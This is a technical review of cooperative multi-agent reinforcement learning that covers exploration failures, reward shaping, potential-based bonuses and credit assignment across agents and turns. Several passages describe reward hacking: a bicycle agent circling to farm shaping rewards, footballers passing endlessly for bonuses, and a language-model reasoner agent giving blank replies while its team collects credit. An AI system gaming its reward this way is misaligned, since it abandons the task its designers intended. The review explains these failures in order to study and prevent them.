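- MAVEN, Mahajan and colleagues' method, keeps QMIX's restriction but gives all agents a shared random signal at the start of each episode. The agents learn a different joint behaviour for each signal and stick with it for the whole episode, so they explore together. In a ten-step game, MAVEN earned 13 while QMIX got stuck at 10. Rashid and colleagues note that the agents have to communicate at the first step to share the signal.

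Learning a separate value for every joint action is impractical when there are many of them. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a larger climbing game in which agents got the top reward only if all of them chose the same risky action. A single network with a separate output for each joint action could represent the game perfectly, but there were too many joint actions for it to learn their values in the time allowed. Networks that split the value among agents at least ranked the mediocre actions correctly.

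### Starting without the penalty

The mismatched pairs in the climbing game are so harmful because they carry a 30-point penalty. In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) therefore train a team on an easier reward first. They reduce the penalty for failed coordination, usually to zero, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Once the team has learned the easier version, they restore the full penalty and continue training. If the team still fails, they go back and add a version with an intermediate penalty.

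The team carries over both its networks and its stored experience. A newly restored penalty produces many bad results at first, which could quickly wipe out what the networks had learned. Stored examples of successful coordination counteract this until new ones replace them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, teams that kept only the networks did worse.

One test of CURO used a hunting game with eight predators and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Two predators next to a prey had to use the "catch" action at the same time to earn 10 points, and a predator that tried it alone lost 2. A predator therefore gains on average from trying to catch only if its partner also tries more than one time in six. QMIX learned nothing useful, and neither did QPLEX, a later method that removes QMIX's restriction on what it can represent. CURO applied to QMIX solved the task, and so did WQMIX, which gives better joint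 actions more weight in training.

Shi and colleagues then required three predators for each catch, and used 16 predators and 16 prey on a larger grid. If the penalty for a failed attempt is still 2 points, an attempt is worthwhile only if each of the predator's two partners also tries at least about 41% of the time. Only CURO solved this version. QPLEX and WQMIX can in principle represent the right values, but their agents still explore by each acting at random, which rarely produces a three-way catch.

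The results in StarCraft, a combat video game, also cast doubt on earlier evidence for QMIX. Rashid and colleagues had introduced a set of 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit, and QMIX won more often than the other methods they tested. But by default, the reward counts damage to the enemy and ignores damage to the team's own units. A unit that attacks without support doesn't lower the reward directly, so relative overgeneralisation hardly arises. When Shi and colleagues gave losses on both sides equal weight, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps. WQMIX won consistently on one map and failed on the other three, while CURO won nearly every battle on all four.

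CURO's teams also took less damage than QMIX teams trained with the default reward. The penalty made the task harder to learn but carried useful information, so removing it permanently would have produced a worse team.

Shi and colleagues also tested simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by separate agents, with a large penalty for moving backwards. CURO improved one policy-gradient method in all four tasks and another in most of them, so the problem affects policy-gradient methods as well as value decomposition. All these comparisons used five training runs per method. The main limitation, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that CURO needs an explicit penalty for failed coordination that the designer can reduce, and many tasks have no such penalty.

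### When the necessary steps earn nothing

Other tasks are hard because the steps that require cooperation earn no reward. In *Laser Learning Environment*, Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues (2024) built a grid game to study this. Coloured laser beams lie between the agents and the exits. An agent can stand safely in a beam of its own colour, which blocks the beam and lets others pass. If an agent enters a beam of another colour, or a teammate stops blocking too early, the agent in the beam dies and the episode ends.

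The team earns 1 point for each gem it collects, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit and 1 more if all of them do. It loses 1 for each agent that dies. Blocking a beam earns nothing. The main test is a 12-by-13 grid with three lasers, four agents and four gems, so the highest possible score is 9. A team that plays perfectly needs about 30 of the 78 steps allowed.

Molinghen and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and independent learners for a million steps, with 20 runs each. VDN did best, but no method got more than half of the agents to the exits. The best policy they found scored 6 of 9 possible points: 4 for collecting all the gems and 2 for exits. The red and yellow agents helped each other past the lasers and reached the exits, while green and blue stayed trapped behind a beam.

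The agents could coordinate. Red held its beam for as long as yellow was in danger, and the learned values clearly favored this. But red and yellow never learned to keep the way open for the other two. Once they had collected their own exit points, they could no longer help, because an agent can't leave an exit tile.

Three common aids to learning did not fix this:

| Addition to VDN | Purpose | Result |
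|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Learn more often from surprising events | Worse |
| Three-step returns | Pass rewards back to earlier actions faster | Worse |
| Curiosity bonus | Reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states | About the same |

Molinghen and colleagues suggest that the first two methods backfired because early contact with a laser either has no effect or kills the agent. Replaying surprising events then mostly means replaying deaths, and passing results back faster makes the steps before a death look dangerous too. The team with prioritised replay never got more than two agents out in any episode, so it had no complete success to learn from. With the curiosity bonus, three agents occasionally escaped. A reward for blocking beams might help, but it can also teach agents to block beams needlessly.

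### How hard the problem can be in theory

These failures may reflect a deeper mathematical limit. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with private observations. This places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No such proof exists for a single agent, even one that sees only part of its environment. The result applies even when the planner knows every rule and probability in advance, so it concerns the difficulty of computing a plan rather than learning one.

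The climbing game shows how different these two difficulties are. Anyone with the payoff table can find the best pair of actions by comparing nine numbers. Learning agents miss it because of how they gather and average experience, which complexity theory does not address.

A worst-case result also describes only the hardest problems in a family, and a particular team may never face one. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified types of team problem with complexity ranging from NEXP down to P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time. They gave efficient algorithms that find the best solution for two useful types of task with a definite goal. They also showed that communication between agents does not change the worst-case complexity of any type they considered, though in practice it can matter a great deal, as it did for Jha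 and colleagues' maze teams. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem gives good reason not to expect one method to find the best policy for every team, but we cannot use it to predict how well a method will do on a given task.

### Leading methods on unfamiliar tasks

Experimental results depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the field relies too much on StarCraft battles and a football game, both of which pit the team against programmed opponents. They tested eleven methods on tasks without opponents, including Overcooked, a simulated warehouse, and a foraging game in which agents often have to pick up food together.

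Four of the methods, called EMC, MASER, EOI and CDS, add incentives to explore and had led the field on StarCraft, football or both. Two simpler methods, MAA2C and MAPPO, train each agent's policy with the help of a critic and have no special incentive to explore. These are average scores on three of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Method | Foraging, seven agents | Warehouse, four robots | Overcooked, small kitchen |
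|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.71 | 6.9 | 287 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.1 | 280 |
| QMIX | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 0 | 11.7 | 87 |
| EMC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| EOI | 0.04 | 12.1 | 280 |
| CDS | 0 | 27.4 | 187 |

EMC and MASER failed on all three tasks, although MASER did best in another game, where four agents had to open a series of doors by standing on pressure plates. Papadopoulos and colleagues think both methods explore badly when rewards are rare, because they use learned values to decide where to explore, and those values mean little until the team has had some success. CDS was the exception among the four, with some of the best results in the warehouse and in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks.

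Value decomposition methods tended to fall behind as teams grew. QPLEX scored 0.98 in a foraging task with two agents, ahead of MAA2C's 0.81, but zero with seven. The more complicated methods could also take much longer to train. In the warehouse task, EMC needed an average of 19 days, compared with nine hours for MAA2C.

The exact rankings may not be reliable. Each score comes from five training runs, and some varied widely. CDS's score of 187 in the small kitchen, for example, has a margin of 133 either way. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used published or default settings with little further tuning, which may have disadvantaged some methods on new tasks. But tuning probably doesn't explain every failure. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where two cooks had to avoid blocking each other, none of the ten methods they tested averaged more than 0.13 points.

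## Adding intermediate rewards

When the necessary steps earn no reward, as in the laser grid, a designer can use shaping to reward some of them, such as holding a beam, passing a ball or putting an onion in the pot. Agents learn quickly from these bonuses because they arrive early and often, but may learn to collect them and neglect the task.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

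Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a row of four positions, with the goal after the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Riding straight to the goal now earns 106. Riding one position forward and back earns 1, so after 107 round trips the bicycle has earned more than by going straight to the goal, and it can keep going.

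The same thing can happen in a team. Suppose two footballers play for up to 100 steps, a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each pass. A pair that passes at every step earns 10, while a pair that passes three times and then scores earns 1.3. The best plan is to pass 99 times and score on the last step, which earns 10.9. But a pair that has already learned to pass at every step would gain only 0.9 by switching to that plan, so training pushes it only weakly towards scoring. With a bonus of 0.005, 100 passes would earn just 0.5, so scoring quickly would be better than never scoring. But the smaller bonus would give beginners less guidance, and it would still be too large in a match of 1,000 steps.

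Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that teams also raise the problem of how to divide bonuses and penalties among players. If the designer adds them up and shares them equally, a player who runs off the pitch lowers the reward of ten teammates who did nothing wrong. If each player keeps its own, the designer has to find a weight for them that keeps players trying to win.

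### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away. In Klassen's example, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, just as it did before the designer added anything.

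With discounting, the bonuses around a loop don't add up to exactly zero. Suppose the potential is 0.2 when the first footballer has the ball in midfield and 0.5 when the second has it near the goal, and γ is 0.9. The forward pass earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. The return pass earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32, which counts as −0.288 because it comes a step later. The total is −0.038. If the first player keeps the ball in midfield for two steps instead, each step earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and the discounted total is again −0.038, so passing back and forth earns the same bonus as waiting.

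The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Starting in state s₀ and ending T steps later in state s_T, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Every other state along the way cancels in the same manner, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no control over its starting state, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term depends on where the episode ends. If a match can end with the ball near the goal, at a potential of 0.8, a team could earn extra reward by keeping the ball there until time ran out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual solution, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The last step then subtracts the 0.8. Every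 policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy before shaping is still the best afterwards.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A different form of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that it is.

Potential-based bonuses only help if the potentials are reasonable. The ideal potential of a state is the return that a perfect policy would earn from there. A designer who knew this would have little need for training, but a rough estimate can be enough. Klassen describes a grid where an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, losing 1 point per step. If the whole trip takes about 100 steps, a simple estimate gives a potential of −90 at the start, −70 after the first flag, −50 after the second and so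 on. The agent then earns a bonus of about 20 for each flag. A designer could similarly base the survey robots' potential on the number of sites still to survey.

How much the agents benefit also depends on the training method. In REINFORCE, a potential-based bonus lowers the return that follows a step in state s by Φ(s), so it acts as a baseline and at best reduces noise. With group-relative advantages based on total scores, the bonus has no effect because every attempt in the group starts from the same prompt. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number from every score, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. To benefit from the bonus, a designer who trains language models this way would need an algorithm that also uses the rewards of individual steps.

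### What changes with several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. When an agent's teammates keep their policies fixed, shaping changes the agent's return by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best response stays the same. The equilibria are therefore unchanged, however many agents receive bonuses. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) reaches the same conclusion.

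The guarantee is weaker for a team than for a single agent. A single agent with a table of action values will eventually find the best policy if it explores enough, so a bad potential only slows its learning. A team may have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and shaping can affect which one it reaches. Devlin and Kudenko explain this by extending an earlier proof that, for simple Q-learners, potential-based bonuses have the same effect on behaviour as using the potentials as initial value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. That guess influences what the agent tries, which changes what its teammates experience and learn.

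The experiment used a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. In the risky branch, both agents choose *a* or *b*, and they earn 10 points if their choices match but lose 10 if they differ. While the second agent chooses at random, the risky branch averages 0 points, so the first agent has reason to avoid it, much as agents in the climbing game avoid the best action.

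Without shaping, the agents learned to match in the risky branch about 72% of the time over 100 runs. Devlin and Kudenko then gave the start a potential of 5, the risky branch 10 and a match 15, and the agents learned to match every time. When they moved the potential of 15 from the match to the mismatch, the agents never settled on matching and took the safe branch instead. The shaping rewards could not make the agents settle on mismatching, because it is not an equilibrium, but they probably caused enough early mismatches that the first agent learned to avoid the risky branch.

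Agents with the bad potential converged after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. So faster learning with bonuses doesn't show that the bonuses are good. The bad potential lowered this team's score by only 1 point, but the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the new equilibrium can be.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried ordinary bonuses that the agents did not have to give back. The agents received 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, and they learned to mismatch. Mismatching earns 30 (the two bonuses minus the penalty), while matching earns 20 and the safe branch 9. This is the passing problem again, except that the agents now lose points at the actual task every time.

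A designer may want to revise the potentials as the team learns. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko later showed this is safe if each bonus uses the first state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the next state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Methods that store old experience and train on it again can easily break this rule. If a program updates the second state's potential but keeps the old value for the first, the terms no longer cancel.

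### Using individual rewards as temporary guides

Potential-based shaping preserves the team's objective, as Wang and colleagues accept, and in Devlin and Kudenko's game it also guided agents to the best policy. Wang and colleagues argue that it does not do this in practice, which is too strong as a general claim. But a designer who can name a few useful skills, such as passing and tackling, may not know what potential to give every position on a football pitch.

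The designer could instead use ordinary bonuses at first and remove them later. Mao and colleagues did this with the routers' local rewards, and Moonshot reduced its bonuses to zero while training Kimi K2.5. Wang and colleagues warn that after an abrupt switch to the team reward alone, agents may quickly forget their skills because that reward is too rare to maintain them.

Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses all the actions during training. The team policy learns from the team reward, using the experience that the individual policy collects. At first, a penalty on the difference between the two policies pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so that it learns basic skills. As this penalty gradually weakens, a second one grows and pulls the individual policy towards whatever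 has helped the team. After training, the agents use only their team policies. In the researchers' tests on simulated football and several simpler simulations, IRAT did better than methods that added the individual and team rewards together or switched between them, even when the individual rewards were misleading.

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) presents MATE, a method that trains a separate policy for each added reward and another for the true reward. All the policies learn from the same experience. At each step, a controller trained only on the true reward selects which policy chooses the agent's action. If an added reward leads to a bad policy, the controller can stop using that policy. The paper shows that MATE converges to the best policy when it uses a simple table-based form of Q-learning, but this result does not automatically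 extend to neural networks.

One test of MATE used a small StarCraft battle with three marines per team. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The added reward counted only damage to the enemy, so it gave agents no credit for staying alive. Agents that learned from the added reward alone won about half their battles, as did agents that learned from the sum or a weighted sum of the two rewards. The true reward alone was too rare to produce a good policy. Only MATE and IRAT consistently won nearly every battle.

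The test suited these methods well because agents that fought for damage alone already won half the battles, which gave the controller plenty of wins to learn from. If the added reward taught agents something that never led to success, the controller would have no basis for choosing between policies. MATE also needs several policies per agent, whereas adding the rewards together needs only one. The test used only one battle scenario, with three agents on each side, so it cannot show how well MATE would work when agents have to combine useful skills in a long sequence.

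### Rewards for fairness and influence

Some bonuses reward agents for how they treat one another instead of for completing a step in the task. In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added a penalty for inequality to agents' individual rewards. An agent lost reward when it earned more than others, which the researchers compared to guilt, or less, which they compared to envy.

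In the earlier sharing example, an agent that withholds its information while its partner shares earns 0.50, and the partner earns −0.02, a gap of 0.52. If the first penalty, guilt, takes away a fraction β of any such lead, withholding earns the agent 0.50 − 0.52β, which is less than the 0.48 it would earn by sharing once β exceeds about 0.04. But if the partner withholds, an agent that also withholds has no lead to be penalized for, and it still does better than by sharing alone. So there are now two equilibria, one in which both agents share and one in which neither does. The penalty makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach it. Adding an envy penalty would make sharing alone even less attractive.

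Envy can still help when agents are able to punish each other. In one of the games, agents could ruin an orchard by picking too quickly, and envious agents learned to punish those that took too much. In another, agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, and guilt made them more willing to clean.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for influencing each other. At each step, an agent considers the other actions it could have taken and estimates how its partners would have responded. The more its actual action changes its partners' behaviour, the larger its bonus. In the same two kinds of game, this raised the group's total reward and helped agents learn to communicate. However, the bonus doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so an agent can earn it by standing in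 a doorway that a teammate wants to get through.

Neither bonus is potential-based, which is an advantage in a dilemma where mutual withholding is the only equilibrium, because a potential-based bonus cannot add a better one. It can, however, help a team choose among existing equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko cite a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Babes and others, in which an agent with potential-based bonuses led another without them to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

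### Agents that learn their own bonuses

A designer could also leave the choice of bonuses to the agents. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent a small neural network that computed an extra reward from what the agent itself could observe. Three agents had 25 steps to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella compared them with agents that learned independently and with agents whose training used a central critic that saw the whole situation. Each method had three training runs of 5,000 episodes:

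| Training | Final score | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned bonuses, independent agents | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| Independent agents | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Central critic | 1.92 | 0.27 |

Akella concludes that learned bonuses cannot overcome the basic limits of decentralised training, and that close coordination requires a central phase of training. But the scores may not be comparable. The task's own reward is minus the agents' distances from the landmarks, minus penalties for collisions, so it cannot exceed zero, and a score of 1.92 must include bonuses. Akella writes that all three methods received hand-written bonuses of 0.5 for each covered landmark, plus a bonus for being close to one. However, the list of settings includes the landmark bonus for the central critic and the independent agents, but not for the agents with learned bonuses.

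The landmark counts make the scores harder to explain. The team with the central critic covered less than a third as many landmarks as the independent agents, yet scored 25 points higher. Akella attributes this to the team finding complementary positions that kept the total distance small, which could explain a score near zero but not one above it. The distance formula is also odd because, as written, it measures how far each agent is from its nearest landmark. Ignoring collisions, three agents gathered around one landmark could score as well as three that had spread out. Scoring all three trained teams on the task's own reward, without bonuses, would show whether the 26-point gap is real.

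The comparison between the two decentralised methods is probably more reliable, though different bonuses may affect it too. The difference of about one point was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the learned bonuses helped. This result covers only one design on one task. Akella acknowledges that other tasks, team sizes and shaping networks could give different results, which is hard to reconcile with calling the limits fundamental.

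Akella also argues theoretically that agents cannot discover the best joint behaviour by following a bonus that depends only on what one agent sees and does, because such a bonus cannot reflect how the agents' actions work together. But these agents also receive the environment's reward, which depends on everyone's actions, and the proof sketch leaves out that reward at the decisive step. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that agents improving their own rewards may end up in an equilibrium that is not the team's best. This is true, but it happens in the climbing game even without bonuses, and central training does not remove the problem either.

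### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the bonuses. In January 2026, Su and colleagues argued that designing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete and that people will instead describe what they want in ordinary language. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system that gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, then had it write a reward function and revise it based on training results. EUREKA's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks.

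Most of this evidence comes from single agents, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with teams are limited. They propose five experiments to test their claims but did not run them. They also point out that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" is ambiguous, since it could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping. A language model has to choose a meaning before writing the reward. The agents in systems like EUREKA still learn from a numerical reward, so someone has to check that it matches the description.

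*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, March 2026) tested the idea on a two-player team in Overcooked, where the pair earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. A language model wrote four reward programs that could each give the two players different bonuses. After automatic checks for errors and excessively large outputs, a new pair trained from scratch with each program. The language model then received the results and wrote four more programs.

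Urgun and Gungor ranked the programs only by the points their teams earned for soup, excluding bonuses. This protects against the passing problem, because a team that collects bonuses but delivers no soup comes last. The language model also received measurements that did not affect the ranking: how evenly the bonuses were divided, whether the two players tended to earn them at the same time, and how strongly the players' actions depended on each other.

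| Kitchen | Soup reward only | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Players must hand things over | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Ring-shaped corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Players have different access | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The improvement was largest where the players could easily block each other or had to pass items to each other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the pair went from less than one soup per episode to more than seven. Papadopoulos and colleagues had found a ring-shaped kitchen almost impossible for ten standard methods, but the set-ups differ, so the results can't be compared directly.

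The numbers probably overstate the benefit. Each generated result is the best of four attempts, and picking the best of several noisy runs raises the score even if the programs are equally good. The reported margins of error describe variation between test episodes, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the teams trained again. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain much of the difference between 180 and 188. The players' actions also became more dependent on each other, which Urgun and Gungor interpret as better coordination. Players who keep getting in each other's way would also show this dependence, so the soup scores are better evidence.

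The study does not show that language models write better rewards than people, because the comparison team received no bonuses. An engineer would probably have added a few, for instance for filling the pot or picking up a finished soup. The first experiment that Su and colleagues propose would compare generated rewards with expert ones on difficult team tasks, with ten training runs for each. They expect the generated rewards to come close to the experts' and take about a tenth of the time to design. They accept that consistently worse results would mean the shift they predict is premature for teams.

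## Spreading credit over a long task

Without reward shaping, a team may receive its only reward at the end, hundreds of steps after the decisions that determined the outcome. If four agents take 25 turns each, a single score is the only feedback on 100 choices.

Discounting makes such late rewards almost disappear. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Suppose a survey robot can set up a radio relay that lets the team survey one more site 500 steps later, for 1 point. The robot gets a higher discounted return by taking an immediate reward of 0.01 instead. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives actions close to a reward a stronger signal, whether or not they contributed to it.

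Removing the discount gives the extra site its full point, but it also credits the relay with everything else that happens over those 500 steps. Suppose each step adds a random amount to the team's reward, independently and with a standard deviation of 1. The undiscounted return then has a standard deviation of about 22, and the robot would need 4,000 attempts with the relay and 4,000 without it for the relay's 1-point benefit to be twice the standard error. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 7, and 400 attempts of each kind are enough to detect an immediate 1-point benefit. But discounting shrinks the relay's late benefit so much that detecting it would take more than nine million attempts of each kind.

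### One score for every turn

Group-relative training of language models usually avoids discounting by giving every turn the same advantage. Suppose that in a successful attempt, a solver makes an error on turn two, then corrects it and finds the answer on turn three, and the agents spend the next three turns repeating the answer. Training reinforces all six turns equally, including the error and the repetition. In a failed attempt, it discourages a good plan because an agent made an error at the last step. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that use tools, where the final reward does not show which turns made a correct answer more or less likely.

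Over many attempts, the errors should become less common because they lower the success rate. The repetition is harder to remove. It doesn't affect the result, so its positive and negative updates cancel on average unless the reward penalizes length.

### Moving the reward to where the outlook changed

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed replacing a late reward with earlier ones. A neural network with memory reads an episode step by step and predicts the final return at each step. The new reward for a step is the change in that prediction. For the survey robots, it might work like this:

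| Event | Predicted sites surveyed | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 5 | 5 |
| The robots drive off | 5 | 0 |
| One robot sets up a relay | 8 | +3 |
| Another damages a wheel | 7 | −1 |
| The episode ends with 7 sites surveyed | 7 | 0 |

The new rewards add up to 7, the same as the original reward. If the robots had surveyed only six sites, the method would have added a correction of −1 at the end.

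With perfect predictions, the average new reward for an action is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the expected final return after taking an action in a given state. The learner no longer has to look ahead, because each action's effect on the final result appears at once in its own reward. It can find out how good an action is by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

These rewards resemble potential-based bonuses, which also reward changes in how promising the situation is. But those bonuses leave the late reward in place, while RUDDER removes it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that removing it matters because late rewards can still slow learning badly. They proved that temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the estimate for the next step, needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows.

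Moving rewards to different steps leaves the best policy unchanged if the new rewards add up to the original return in every possible episode. Every policy then keeps the same expected return, even if the rewards go to the wrong steps. Bad predictions can therefore slow learning but cannot make a worse policy optimal.

The guarantee assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.99, moving a reward 500 steps earlier multiplies its value by about 150, and this can easily change which policy is best. The newer method in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* also keeps the total reward the same but allows the learning algorithm to discount the new rewards afterwards. If it does, the best policy can change even though the undiscounted total stays the same.

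Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games, each with three random seeds. It learned faster than the same algorithm without reward redistribution in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23, which is only weak evidence of a general advantage. The improvement was much clearer in four games that the researchers chose for their long-delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that the prediction network takes extra time to train, performs poorly on very long sequences and can create misleading rewards.

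### Dividing the reward among agents as well

RUDDER was designed for one agent. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extended the idea to teams with a method called AREL. Its network compares observations across steps and agents, then produces one reward per step for the whole team. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, AREL gave higher rewards when two agents near the same landmark moved apart.

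Because all agents share AREL's rewards, the guarantee about the total still applies, but only if the predicted rewards add up exactly to the real return. A trained network's predictions will usually be slightly wrong. In StarCraft, Xiao and colleagues mixed the predicted rewards with the original final reward. On the map where they compared different mixtures, using the predicted rewards alone lowered the win rate by about 10%.

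AREL did better than three other redistribution methods, including RUDDER, in three simulated tasks with 15 agents. It also had the highest win rate on two of three StarCraft maps and roughly tied for first on the third. On one map, it beat MAVEN, the method that helps QMIX agents explore together. The team there already had enough useful experience, so identifying which moments had mattered helped more than exploring differently.

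In *STAS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also divided each step's reward among the agents, using Shapley values that they estimated by hiding randomly chosen agents from the network. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested in a two-agent game and several small simulations.

But individual shares can change the best policy even when they add up to the team's reward. In the earlier example, a rover earned more under Shapley values for duplicating a teammate's work than for surveying a new site. Keeping the total the same is guaranteed to preserve an agent's incentives only if the agent receives the whole total.

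Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, claim to solve this problem. Their method gives agent i the following reward at step t:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the episode) × final reward

Suppose a football team scores and receives 1 point. If one pass gets 30% of the credit for the episode and the passer gets 60% of the credit for that step, the passer's reward for the pass is 0.18. The agents' shares add up to 1 at each step, and the steps' shares add up to 1 over the episode. The network also uses information about how the episode ended, and it learned much less reliably without it.

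The paper contains a proof that these rewards are potential-based and so preserve the best policies. However, an ordinary potential depends only on the current state, while the one in this proof depends on the final reward and on shares calculated from the whole episode, so Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. For example, an agent would receive 4.5 if the team earned 9 and the agent got half the credit, but only 2 if the team earned 10 and the agent got a fifth, so it could prefer the episode with the lower team reward. Adding the original team reward, as in the proof, gives the agent 13.5 and 12, so it could still prefer that episode.

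A second proof, that each agent's policy update keeps its original direction, has a similar gap. It treats the agent's share as a constant that only changes the size of the update, but the share varies between episodes. The method can therefore reinforce some successes much more than others. The proofs would hold if each agent's overall share were fixed in advance, but then the share could not reflect what the agent had done.

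TAR² may still be useful without the guarantee. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, it earned higher rewards than AREL, STAS and dividing the reward equally among steps and agents in all three football tasks and all three small battle simulations. In football, it matched or beat training with hand-designed rewards given at every step.

These tasks made redistribution easier than it might be elsewhere. Kapoor et al. and Xiao et al. both took tasks that gave frequent rewards, added the rewards up and withheld the total until the end. So there was a sensible way to divide the total, and it contained much more information than a win or a loss. A redistribution method has far less information to use when a language-model team gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

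### How dividing by the number of turns can reward silence

The training formula can also change how much credit a turn receives. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, discussed earlier, investigates why the reasoner in a two-agent system called ReMA often left the work to the planner. The agents take turns. Both are copies of the same language model with different instructions, and training credits every turn with the whole team's result.

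In one example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner gave a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner copied out 2,520. In a team trained with the paper's remedy, the planner asked the reasoner to count the letters, and the reasoner found both repetitions and the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

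The researchers trace this behaviour to a step meant to stop long attempts from dominating training, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of +1.73, as in the earlier example of eight attempts, each turn receives +0.87 in the shorter attempt and +0.29 in the longer one. The choice that made the attempt short therefore gets three times as much reinforcement as a choice in the longer attempt.

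The paper's theorem states this more generally. Take two attempts that start the same way and earn the same reward, with T_S turns in the shorter one and T_L in the longer one. Let κ be the size of a given turn's update in the longer attempt divided by its size in the shorter attempt, before the formula divides by the number of turns. The turn has more effect on training in the shorter attempt whenever

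κ < T_L / T_S

In the example, T_L / T_S is 3, so the long attempt's update would have to start out more than three times as large as the short attempt's to have more effect.

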